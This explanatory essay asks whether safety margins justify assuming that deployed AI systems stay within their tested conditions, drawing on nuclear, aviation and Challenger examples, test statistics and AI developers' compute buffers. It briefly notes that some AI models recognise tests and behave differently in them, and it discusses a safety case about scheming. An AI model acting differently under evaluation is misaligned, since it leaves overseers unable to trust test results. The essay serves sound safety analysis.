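# Whether safety margins can justify assuming that a deployed AI system stays within its tested operating regime

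## Safety cases, safety margins and operating regimes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Developers write one before a major decision, such as whether to release a product or start up a plant, and a reviewer or regulator then examines it. Because tests never reproduce the conditions of use exactly, engineers usually leave a safety margin, a gap between what they expect the system to face and the point at which it would fail. For AI systems, it is open to dispute whether a wide margin also justifies assuming that the deployed system will stay within the conditions in which its developers tested it, because people, organisations and the system itself may all behave differently after deployment.

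Safety cases come from industries in which a single failure can kill many people. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally shown that their systems were safe by following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine a system's safety comprehensively. Safety cases later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Their effectiveness is hard to judge. Most practitioners believe they work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do. Feakins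 and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed only part of the practice. Older industries maintain a safety case from first design to decommissioning, whereas much of the AI literature treats it as a justification for release. A safety case written only for release depends heavily on its assumptions about the months that follow.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose that a company wants an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on instruction, to produce some of the code in its products. It runs a three-month trial. Engineers review every change that the agent proposes, each of them handling up to 20 changes a day, and the company plants faulty changes among the real ones to see how many slip through. It is willing to accept one missed fault in 50. In the trial the reviewers miss one in 200. (The figures are only illustrative.)

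A safety case for this agent would start from a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Here the claim would be that, under this review process, no more than one harmful change in 50 will reach the products. The evidence is the trial record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the record to the claim. It has to show, for instance, that no code reaches a product without review, and that the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the ones the agent really makes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines claim, argument and evidence in much the same terms.

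The safety case also needs to state its environment, meaning the conditions under which the argument is valid. Buhl and colleagues call this the scope. For the coding agent, it would include the agent's version and permissions, the kind of product and the reviewers' workload. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety is meaningless without reference to an environment, because that is where the hazards are. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

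The operating environment is hard to state precisely because a term like "human review" can mean either reading the code an agent writes or approving the actions it asks to perform, such as running a privileged command or opening a file of passwords. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely than others to approve such actions without a close look. The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, but it suggests that a company that has tested one kind of review should not assume it has tested the other.

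Outside reviewers had the same difficulty with Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case rests on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers report that the case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. They could not tell whether it extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "AI model" included the tools and memory attached to the language model. They also wanted the case to state and justify how long it would remain valid, because Google DeepMind was actively working to add many of the capabilities that could undermine it.

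*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what a fuller statement involves. It drafts a safety case for a coding agent that would write product code at a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The part of the case on code review applies only to a particular combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code, not merge it into the product, until the company has validated the new combination. Such a requirement is a validity condition, meaning a stated, checkable condition that must hold for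 the safety case to remain in force. The draft is an exercise, and Barrett and colleagues have yet to gather most of its evidence. They also list the 1 in 10,000 figure among their open doubts, because they have not derived it from anything.

### Margins and regimes

In a document on nuclear plants, the OECD calls "safety margin" a "fuzzy term", because people generally agree that a margin is the distance between two values but agree much less on which two. When judging a deployment, it is useful to define the safety margin as the distance between the conditions that engineers expect the system to encounter and the point at which it fails.

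The coding company expects each reviewer to handle at most 20 changes a day. Suppose its engineers estimate from the trial results that reviewers would begin to miss more than one fault in 50, the most the company permits, at about 60 changes a day. The margin in operating conditions is then 40 changes a day. There is also a margin in outcomes, because reviewers in the trial missed one fault in 200. The company measured the margin in outcomes, but it inferred the margin in conditions from an assumption about how missed faults increase with workload.

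An operating regime is a range of conditions within which a system and its surroundings keep behaving in the same way. While their queues are short, reviewers read each change line by line, and an extra change takes a little of their attention. Beyond some workload they may start to skim, and missed faults then increase in a different pattern. The tested regime is the part of the operating regime that the tests sampled, which here is up to 20 changes a day, with these engineers, over these three months. If no reviewer in the trial was busy enough to skim, the trial cannot show where skimming begins. If it begins at 35 changes a day, the estimate of 60 is probably too high, because the company derived it from reviewers who were still reading line by line.

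Established industries have related concepts. Licence Condition 23, enforced by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires a nuclear operator's safety case to demonstrate that an operation is safe and to identify the limits needed for safety. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, describes these limits as keeping a facility within a "safe operating envelope". Bloomfield and Rushby call a region of operation in which a system remains safe, such as a range of pressures and temperatures in a reactor, a "viability domain". An envelope or viability domain marks where operation is acceptable, and its edges need not coincide with those of an operating regime, within which behaviour is uniform. For example, reviewers could already be skimming while their miss rate was still within the company's limit.

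### Two meanings of "stays within its regime"

The claim that a deployed system stays within its regime may mean that conditions remain in the tested range, with reviewers still receiving no more than 20 changes a day, from the same version of the agent, for the same kind of product. It may also mean that these conditions still produce the same outcomes, so that a reviewer with 20 changes a day still misses only one fault in 200. The company can confirm the workload by counting changes and still be wrong about the miss rate.

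Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases depend on predictability. The same inputs produce the same outputs, and once engineers have validated a system, its justification largely holds until the next design change or certification. These assumptions are less reliable for AI systems. The supplier of a language model may update it without telling the company that built a product on it, so that the same request produces a different result. The human part of the system can also change, even if the software doesn't.

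Real code review provides some evidence of this. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, using 11,429 reviews from about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest tenths of experience. The typical size of a proposed change stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, which counts against a general softening of standards. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated and inspected less, but they had no direct measure of code quality and do not claim to have established the cause. The agents may simply have improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable. On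 either explanation, a safety case based on a trial early in those seven months would have relied on a review process that no longer operated in quite the same way by the end.

Reviewers' attention is itself a condition, so one could fairly say that the conditions did change. If a safety case listed every condition, the two meanings would be nearly the same. No safety case does, so the practical question is whether outcomes stay the same under the conditions its writers thought to record. Attention is easy to leave out of that list and hard to measure.

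### The disputed argument

With these terms in place, the reasoning from a margin to the safety of a deployed system has four steps:

1. In the tested regime, harm stayed below the limit by a margin.
2. Deployment will depart from that regime by less than the margin.
3. Near the tested regime the system behaves as it did inside it.
4. So the deployed system is safe.

Because the estimated failure point is 60 changes a day, the company has a reason to tolerate a rise from 20 to 25 without repeating the trial. If its reviewers had only just met the standard at 20, a single busy afternoon would put the claim in doubt. Requiring deployment to match the test in every detail would be unreasonable, and no industry does this.

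Step 2, however, is a prediction about what people and machines will do after release, and the size of the margin doesn't affect whether that prediction is correct. How many changes the reviewers will face depends on how much work managers give the agent once they see that it is cheap. The company needs separate evidence about this, perhaps from similar deployments, or a way to limit the workload. Nuclear operators take the second approach. ONR expects them to run a surveillance programme that shows continuing compliance with the limits in the safety case, and to base those limits, where possible, on quantities that staff can readily measure. A coding company could likewise cap the number of changes per reviewer, but it could hardly cap reviewers' inattention.

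Part of the margin may also be needed to cover measurement error. ONR asks for margins large enough to cover instrument error, drift and delays between measurements, so that a plant that appears to comply is not actually over the limit. A company that has set aside some of its margin for errors in the trial cannot use the same part to absorb changes in deployment. Keeping each change small is not enough either. In the foreword to a report on nuclear plants, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2007) relayed experts' concern that successive modifications can together have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Such changes could challenge a plant's original safety margins while the plant still met every regulatory requirement.

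Step 3 concerns how the system responds to conditions. The evidence for it has to come from tests at and beyond the edge of the tested regime, or from a good understanding of why the system behaves as it does. The company's figure of 60 already depends on this step. If reviewers start skimming at 35 changes a day, the failure point is closer and the margin smaller than the company believed, so a departure that looked safe under step 2 may not be. Step 3 can also fail without any departure in the recorded conditions, if reviewers with the same workload come to read less carefully.

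### Feedback and the socio-technical system

Deployment exposes a system to feedback as well as outside disturbances, which complicates the dispute. A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which a system's output changes its own later inputs. Some loops damp deviations, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room is too warm. Others amplify them, as when diners in a crowded restaurant raise their voices to be heard, which makes the room louder, so that everyone has to speak up further. Whether a loop damps or amplifies a deviation depends on the loop gain, the fraction of the deviation that comes back after one pass round the loop.

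Both kinds of loop could arise around the coding agent. Good early results may lead reviewers to trust it and managers to give it more work, which lengthens the queues and leaves less time to review each change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests such a pattern, reporting that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show that either habit led to the other. A damping loop could arise if a fault that reaches a customer prompts the company to tighten its review. A three-month trial with a fixed workload would reveal little about these loops, because the company held constant the things they would change.

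None of these effects would appear in a study of the agent alone. They belong to the socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the users, operators, organisations and rules around it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that complex systems can fail because the system boundary was drawn too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm. They urge analysts to consider how people adapt to a system and use it in ways its designers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues could not make a case for their fictional company's agent as they had first framed it. The case became feasible, at least on paper, after they widened the system to include the software development process, how the organisation learns, and the robots' working environment.

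Their one remaining doubt was that continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this doubt as highly severe and judge that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it. That seems right for evidence gathered before release. Records of how employees behave while the agent is in use could still reveal such a change, but only after it had begun.

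## What a safety margin and a test record each establish

Before release, a company can support a safety claim with a calculated margin, a record of tests, or both. Each relies on assumptions about what will happen after release. These assumptions are easiest to see in the industries that developed the methods, because engineers there have had to write many of them down.

### Factors of safety and the design basis

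Aircraft designers use a factor of safety, which expresses a margin as a ratio instead of a distance. The US rules for large airliners, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), start from the limit load, the largest load that the designers expect in service. The structure has to carry this load without harmful permanent deformation. Multiplying the limit load by 1.5 gives the ultimate load, which the structure has to carry for at least three seconds without failing. If the designers expect a fitting to carry at most 100 kilonewtons, it has to hold 150. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of the rules, still contained a section on the factor of safety in July 2026.

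The factor leaves room for things the designers do not know, such as an unusually violent gust or a flaw in the metal. This works only if the limit load is roughly right, so the regulations also govern how designers determine it. Designers must validate their methods against loads measured in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. They must also account for how bending in the structure can shift load onto other parts.

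A single safety margin covers less than the term suggests. According to Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article on aircraft structures, engineers calculate margins for each part, often at several places on it, and each margin applies to one load condition, one location and one mode of failure. The coding company's margin, a factor of three between 20 and 60 changes a day, is just as specific. It covers the risk of overloading reviewers, but not faults they would fail to recognise however much time they had.

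Nuclear engineers start from a "design basis", which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the worst-case environmental challenges a system must cope with. Because nobody can list every event that might strike a reactor, the engineers choose and justify a few extreme ones, such as the heaviest object that could crash into the reactor building or the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to survive them. A plant that survives the largest tsunami should also survive smaller ones.

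The method works for tsunamis because they can be ranked by size. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the method to be difficult to apply to AI, where engineers may not be able to list enough kinds of event to cover what could happen. The coding company could define a largest credible queue of changes, but it would struggle to do the same for misunderstandings between the agent and the person instructing it, which have no obvious scale.

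Some events lie beyond the design basis, either because engineers considered them and judged them not credible or because nobody thought of them. Backup equipment and fault-tolerant design can often handle events within the design basis, but Bloomfield and Rushby call resilience to events beyond it a more formidable challenge. A limit load, like a largest credible tsunami, is a judgement about what the system will face, and engineers make it before they calculate the margin.

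### From a factor to a probability

Two structures with the same factor of safety can have very different chances of failing if one faces steady loads and the other erratic ones. Structural engineers can take this variation into account with a reliability index, which is the mean strength minus the mean load, divided by the square root of the summed variances. (A variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) With μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation, and S and L for strength and load:

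β = (μ_S − μ_L) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)

For example, a part might have a mean strength of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and carry a load with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The means differ by 4, and the variances, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1, so the index is 4. The part fails when the load exceeds the strength. If strength and load vary independently and are both normally distributed, strength minus load is also normally distributed, and the part fails only when that difference falls more than four standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this is about 3 in 100,000.

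Now suppose that the mean load after deployment turns out to be 8. The index drops to 2 and the probability of failure rises to about 2.3%, more than 700 times what it was, although the average load is still well below the average strength. A change in spread can also do damage without touching the ratio of the means:

| Mean load | Standard deviation of load | Mean strength ÷ mean load | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
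|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 0.28% |

These probabilities also depend heavily on assuming a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 1/(1 + β²), which is 1 in 17 for an index of 4. Engineers seldom have enough data on extreme values to check the shape there, so a figure like 3 in 100,000 is partly an extrapolation from ordinary loads to extreme ones.

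The index describes a deployed system only if four conditions hold. The engineers must know how the system fails, because otherwise they cannot say what to measure as its strength. The system's response must change without jumps as the load rises. If reviewers switch from reading to skimming at 35 changes a day, a curve fitted to lighter workloads will overestimate their breaking point. The load must not depend on the response, as it would if quick approvals led managers to send more work. Finally, the loads in service must follow the distribution that the engineers measured.

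Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that engineers can build a bridge or an engine for harsher conditions than it will meet, and then trust it in ordinary ones. This reasoning depends on continuity and on an identifiable stress factor, such as weight or heat, and software normally lacks both. A program tends to fail on a specific and unobvious combination of events, which need not be extreme. Even where a program has something like a load, such as the number of tasks an operating system is running, they found no clear understanding of how it affects the program's behaviour. They regarded stress testing more as a way of finding bugs than of measuring reliability.

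A coding agent with human reviewers is a mixed case. Workload is a plausible stress factor for the reviewers, and a company could measure how the share of errors they miss rises with it. It is harder to find a similar factor for the agent's errors.

A wide margin can protect against a shift in load. If the part in the example had a mean strength of 14, the index would still be 6 after the mean load rose to 8, and failure would be extremely unlikely. An engineer who can put a limit on the shift can therefore choose a margin to cover it, but the calculation doesn't provide that limit. The figure of 3 in 100,000 was calculated by assuming a mean load of 6, so it isn't evidence that the mean load will stay at 6.

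### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. On several earlier flights, gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, and NASA had kept flying the shuttle.

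The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, examined the reasoning that had made the erosion seem acceptable. On an earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

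Feynman thought this was a strange use of the term. Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks under the expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, because the crack goes only a third of the way through, but on Feynman's view the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The booster designers had not intended the O-rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was happening that they did not understand.

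The cutting experiment measured roughly how much damage a ring could take. Officials knew much less about how much damage the gas would do next time. They had a mathematical model of the erosion, but its key relationship came from a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some data points were as much as twice the curve's value and others as little as half, so erosion of twice the predicted depth would have been unremarkable. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, since it depended on holes in the putty around the joint. Feynman also noted that gas had blown past rings it had not eaten through. A ring could therefore fail in a way that the depth of erosion didn't measure.

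The cold on launch day also took the O-rings outside the conditions of earlier flights. An extract from the commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986) gives the air temperature at launch as 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch. O-rings had shown heat damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, and on every launch below 61°F. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had at first recommended against launching below 53°F, and one of them told investigators that the forecast was "way below our data base". However, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the main report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, found that NASA's booster managers had believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded rings, provided the joints passed a leak check at a given pressure.

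A similar objection applies to the coding company's factor of three, because nobody has seen its reviewers handle 60 changes a day. If they start skimming at 35, the company can count on uniform behaviour only up to 1.75 times the expected workload.

### What a clean test record shows

A developer who cannot calculate a margin may still have a record of successful tests, but Feynman pointed out that such a record provides little information about rare failures. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote that if the managers were right, tests would produce only perfect flights, from which nobody could work out a precise figure. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. That record was almost certain if the managers were right and 79% likely if the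 engineers were, so it gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other.

A simple formula, the rule of three, gives the most that a clean record can establish. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

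(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is 0.03% for 10,000 clean tests and about 12% for the shuttle's 24 flights.

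Failures during the tests raise the bound. The coding company's reviewers missed one planted fault in 200, against a limit of one in 50. If the company had planted exactly 200 faults and the reviewers had missed one, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be just over 2.3%, and the company could not claim to have met its 2% limit. With 400 planted faults and two misses, the bound would be about 1.6%, so the larger trial would support the claim even though the measured margin is the same.

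Testing alone is impractical for supporting very demanding claims. The draft safety case by Barrett and colleagues, written for a fictional company, uses a limit of 1 in 10,000. To support that limit from a clean record alone, the company would need about 30,000 clean three-month periods, or 7,500 years of operation. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, this would take seven and a half years.

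Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that the program survives a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours of failure-free operation, which is more than 100,000 years, to give the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

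A billion hours is a realistic standard, since requirements for civil airliners allow fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with a failure rate at that limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Observers can reach high confidence in a program sooner if they have good reasons to trust it before testing. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must already believe, before testing, that it has an even chance of running nearly that long. The test then adds almost nothing, so the observer's confidence depends mainly on whatever justified the earlier belief.

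Fixing the faults that tests reveal helps less and less, because the faults that show up most often are found and fixed first. In test data on a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

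All of these results assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The assumption is even harder to satisfy for an AI model, since some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

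Cheaper computing has since made much longer test runs possible. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintained that the claims one can credibly make about a system before it enters service are still limited. They said they had not set a fixed numerical ceiling, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Simulation had made very extensive testing feasible, but it shifted the doubt to the simulator and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. A company that ran its coding agent on a million simulated tasks overnight would still depend on its method for deciding which results were harmful.

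### When some use falls outside the tested regime

Suppose that a fraction e of a system's use falls outside the tested regime, and that the developer knows nothing about how the system performs there. Inside the tested regime, n clean tests put the failure rate at no more than about 3/n. Outside it, the rate could be anything up to 1. The bound on the overall failure rate is therefore:

(1 − e)(3/n) + e

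If e is 0.1%, or one use in a thousand, the bound is 0.13% after 10,000 clean tests and 0.10% after 1,000,000. A hundred times as much testing barely lowers the bound because it can never fall below e. If each three-month deployment counts as a single use, then for the bound to meet Barrett and colleagues' target of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 10,000 deployments could leave the tested regime, no matter how many tests the company ran.

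The developer also has to estimate e. If it could inspect a random sample of about 3,000 real uses and found none outside the tested regime, the rule of three would again put e below 0.1%. But there are no real uses to inspect before release. A pilot can supply some, but only from the users and projects in the pilot, and e may grow once the system reaches others.

It is also hard to decide what counts as outside the regime. If the company tested reviewers with up to 20 changes to read, a reviewer with 21 is technically outside it, but the company still knows something about how that reviewer will perform. A new version of the agent, or a project in a programming language that the trial didn't include, is a different kind of departure. The formula treats all these cases alike, which makes it too pessimistic about the first.

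### Extrapolating beyond the tests

An engineer who understands a system, or has records of similar ones, may be able to show that it fails in at most a fraction q of the uses outside the tested regime. The bound then becomes (1 − e)(3/n) + eq. With e still at 0.1% and q at 5%, the bound is 0.035% after 10,000 clean tests and about 0.005% after 1,000,000, so further testing is worthwhile again. Most of the case for tolerating departures from tested conditions depends on finding a credible value for q.

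A safety margin can provide one for departures of the kind it measures. The coding company's workload margin keeps q small when the number of changes rises modestly, provided the company's estimate of the failure point is roughly right. The margin cannot lower q for a new programming language.

Aviation law has long allowed manufacturers to extrapolate from tests under certain conditions. Under the 2010 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer could rely on structural analysis only if experience had shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Regulators could also demand tests at the ultimate load where tests at the limit load might be inadequate.

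NASA could have estimated the shuttle's risk better from the records of similar rockets than it did with its own figure of 1 in 100,000. Feynman reports that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures. Feynman thought a rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. A shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk to about 1 in 50 at best. NASA officials objected that the figures came from unmanned rockets and that a manned vehicle was necessarily more reliable. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. One accident cannot establish a rate, but a loss that early is much more likely if the risk is 1 in 50 than if it is 1 in 100,000.

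Software offers fewer comparisons of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence from earlier products counts only to the extent that the new one resembles them, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even if the products were perfectly similar, a short history would support only a modest conclusion. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should put the probability of success on the next attempt at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a developer whose last ten releases all met their safety standard would still have a 1 in 12 chance of missing it with the next.

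Barrett and colleagues give a more general account of when extrapolation can work. They distinguish four levels of access to evidence, based on whether the system exists and how much people can observe and test it.

| Level | System | Main evidence | How reviewers can judge the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exists, with bounded and well-understood behaviour | Direct measurement, testing and experience of use | Check it against the system |
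| 2 | Exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively, because its environment is unbounded, it adapts, or the important events are rare | Tests within a limited range, similar systems, components, experience of use, mature theories of extrapolation | Check it in part and state the remaining doubt |
| 3 | Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components, mature theory, established practice | Compare the argument with precedent and theory |
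| 4 | Has no precedent, such as a superintelligence | Analogy, historical base rates, theoretical argument | Assess the quality of the reasoning |

Even at level 1, engineers rely on simplified models, but they know how far each model departs from the truth and where it stops working. At level 2, they know this only within the range they have tested. Level 3 still allows serious decisions. Barrett and colleagues observe that licensing authorities routinely approve unbuilt plants and vehicles by comparing them with earlier designs. They put their own fictional coding agent at level 3, and attribute even that to the additional controls the company plans to build around it.

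Barrett and colleagues' description of level 2 fits present AI systems best, although they do not assign these systems to a level themselves. The systems exist, and anyone with access can test them. Barrett and colleagues consider the systems' surroundings too vast to list accurately, but think a representative set might be possible. The systems respond to what users and other programs do, and the worst harms are rare. A model that is planned but not yet trained would belong at level 3.

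Level 2 leaves room for extrapolation, so the reply to the pessimistic bound is sound in principle. But the reply depends on "mature theories of extrapolation", which Bloomfield and Rushby say methods for assuring AI lack. Engineers cannot yet explain in detail how a trained model works, so they have to treat it as a black box and rely on random tests and simulated attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence.

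One well-known regularity in the field is that models become more capable as developers use more computing power and data. Barrett and colleagues accept that this has been broadly true so far but question whether it will continue. Even if it does, it describes only what models can do. A company estimating q needs to know how often a model and the people around it fail in untested conditions.

For systems at levels 1 and 2, Barrett and colleagues recommend focusing on technical evidence and on finding where simplified models fail. The coding company could follow this advice by raising the workload in its trial until reviewers began to miss too many faults, which would replace the estimate of 60 changes a day with a measurement. It could run similar trials with new languages and new versions of the agent. But it would still have no argument for setting q much below 1 for a change in conditions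 that nobody had thought to test.

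## Safety buffers in AI developers' policies

In 2023 and 2024, three leading AI developers wrote a safety margin into their policies. Because models tend to become more capable as training uses more computing power, the developers planned to test their models after fixed increases in computing power. Two of them also aimed to set warning tests that would trigger well below the level of capability they considered dangerous, leaving a safety buffer between the two levels.

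These rules appeared in frontier safety policies, in which a company explains how it will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one.

### Warning tests at fixed steps

Anthropic put the first of these policies into effect in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It described capabilities that would require stricter security and safeguards, and promised to pause training if a model approached those capabilities before the safeguards were ready. But thorough tests take time, so a developer can run them only occasionally, and a model might pass a dangerous level of capability between tests.

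Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and it aimed for tests that would trigger while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

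Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and a sixfold safety buffer means the warning test triggers at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 10 units, finds nothing, and tests it again after a fourfold step, just before 40. The second test triggers while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the step so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

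If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and carry on. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had triggered too early, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and consider deleting them.

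OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a smaller step between tests and no numerical buffer. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. It relied on forecasts to give it time to prepare. If it expected a model to reach "high" risk in some category, it would strengthen security and have safeguards in place by the time the model reached that level, or else hold back deployment.

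Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, called for testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and used a safety buffer of the same size. A model just short of the warning level at one test could therefore reach the dangerous level by the next. Google DeepMind said it wanted to be confident that models would reach the warning level before they came within a factor of six of the dangerous level, so the actual buffer might have been larger.

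| First version of the policy | Test after effective compute grows by | Also test after | Buffer below the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough | no number; relied on forecasts |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

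The time limits in the table exist because a model can improve without a large new training run. Developers can fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or give it better instructions and tools.

### How long a buffer lasts

A buffer measured in compute gives a developer a limited amount of time. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A buffer of size b is used up when gᵗ = b, so it lasts

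t = ln(b) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its researchers also estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. If computing power grew fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year, and a fourfold buffer would last about six months.

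The estimate for algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time of about 5 to 14 months. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computing power, that range implies overall growth of 9 to 26 times a year. The estimate also covers only the years up to 2023, and progress may have sped up or slowed down since.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | A fourfold buffer lasts | A sixfold buffer lasts |
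|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15 times | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30 times | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

The duration is not very sensitive to the growth rate, because the formula uses logarithms. Doubling growth from 15 to 30 times a year shortens the time a fourfold buffer lasts by only about five weeks. For the same reason, a developer that wants twice as much time needs to square the buffer, from 4 to 16.

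The last row shows what might happen if AI systems began to speed up AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for ninefold growth. If progress then went twice as fast, a year would bring two years' worth of growth, or 81-fold, and every buffer would last half as long. Anthropic offers these figures only as an illustration, but all three companies listed the ability to speed up or automate AI research as a capability that worried them. A model with that ability could therefore reduce the warning time that a buffer provides for later models.

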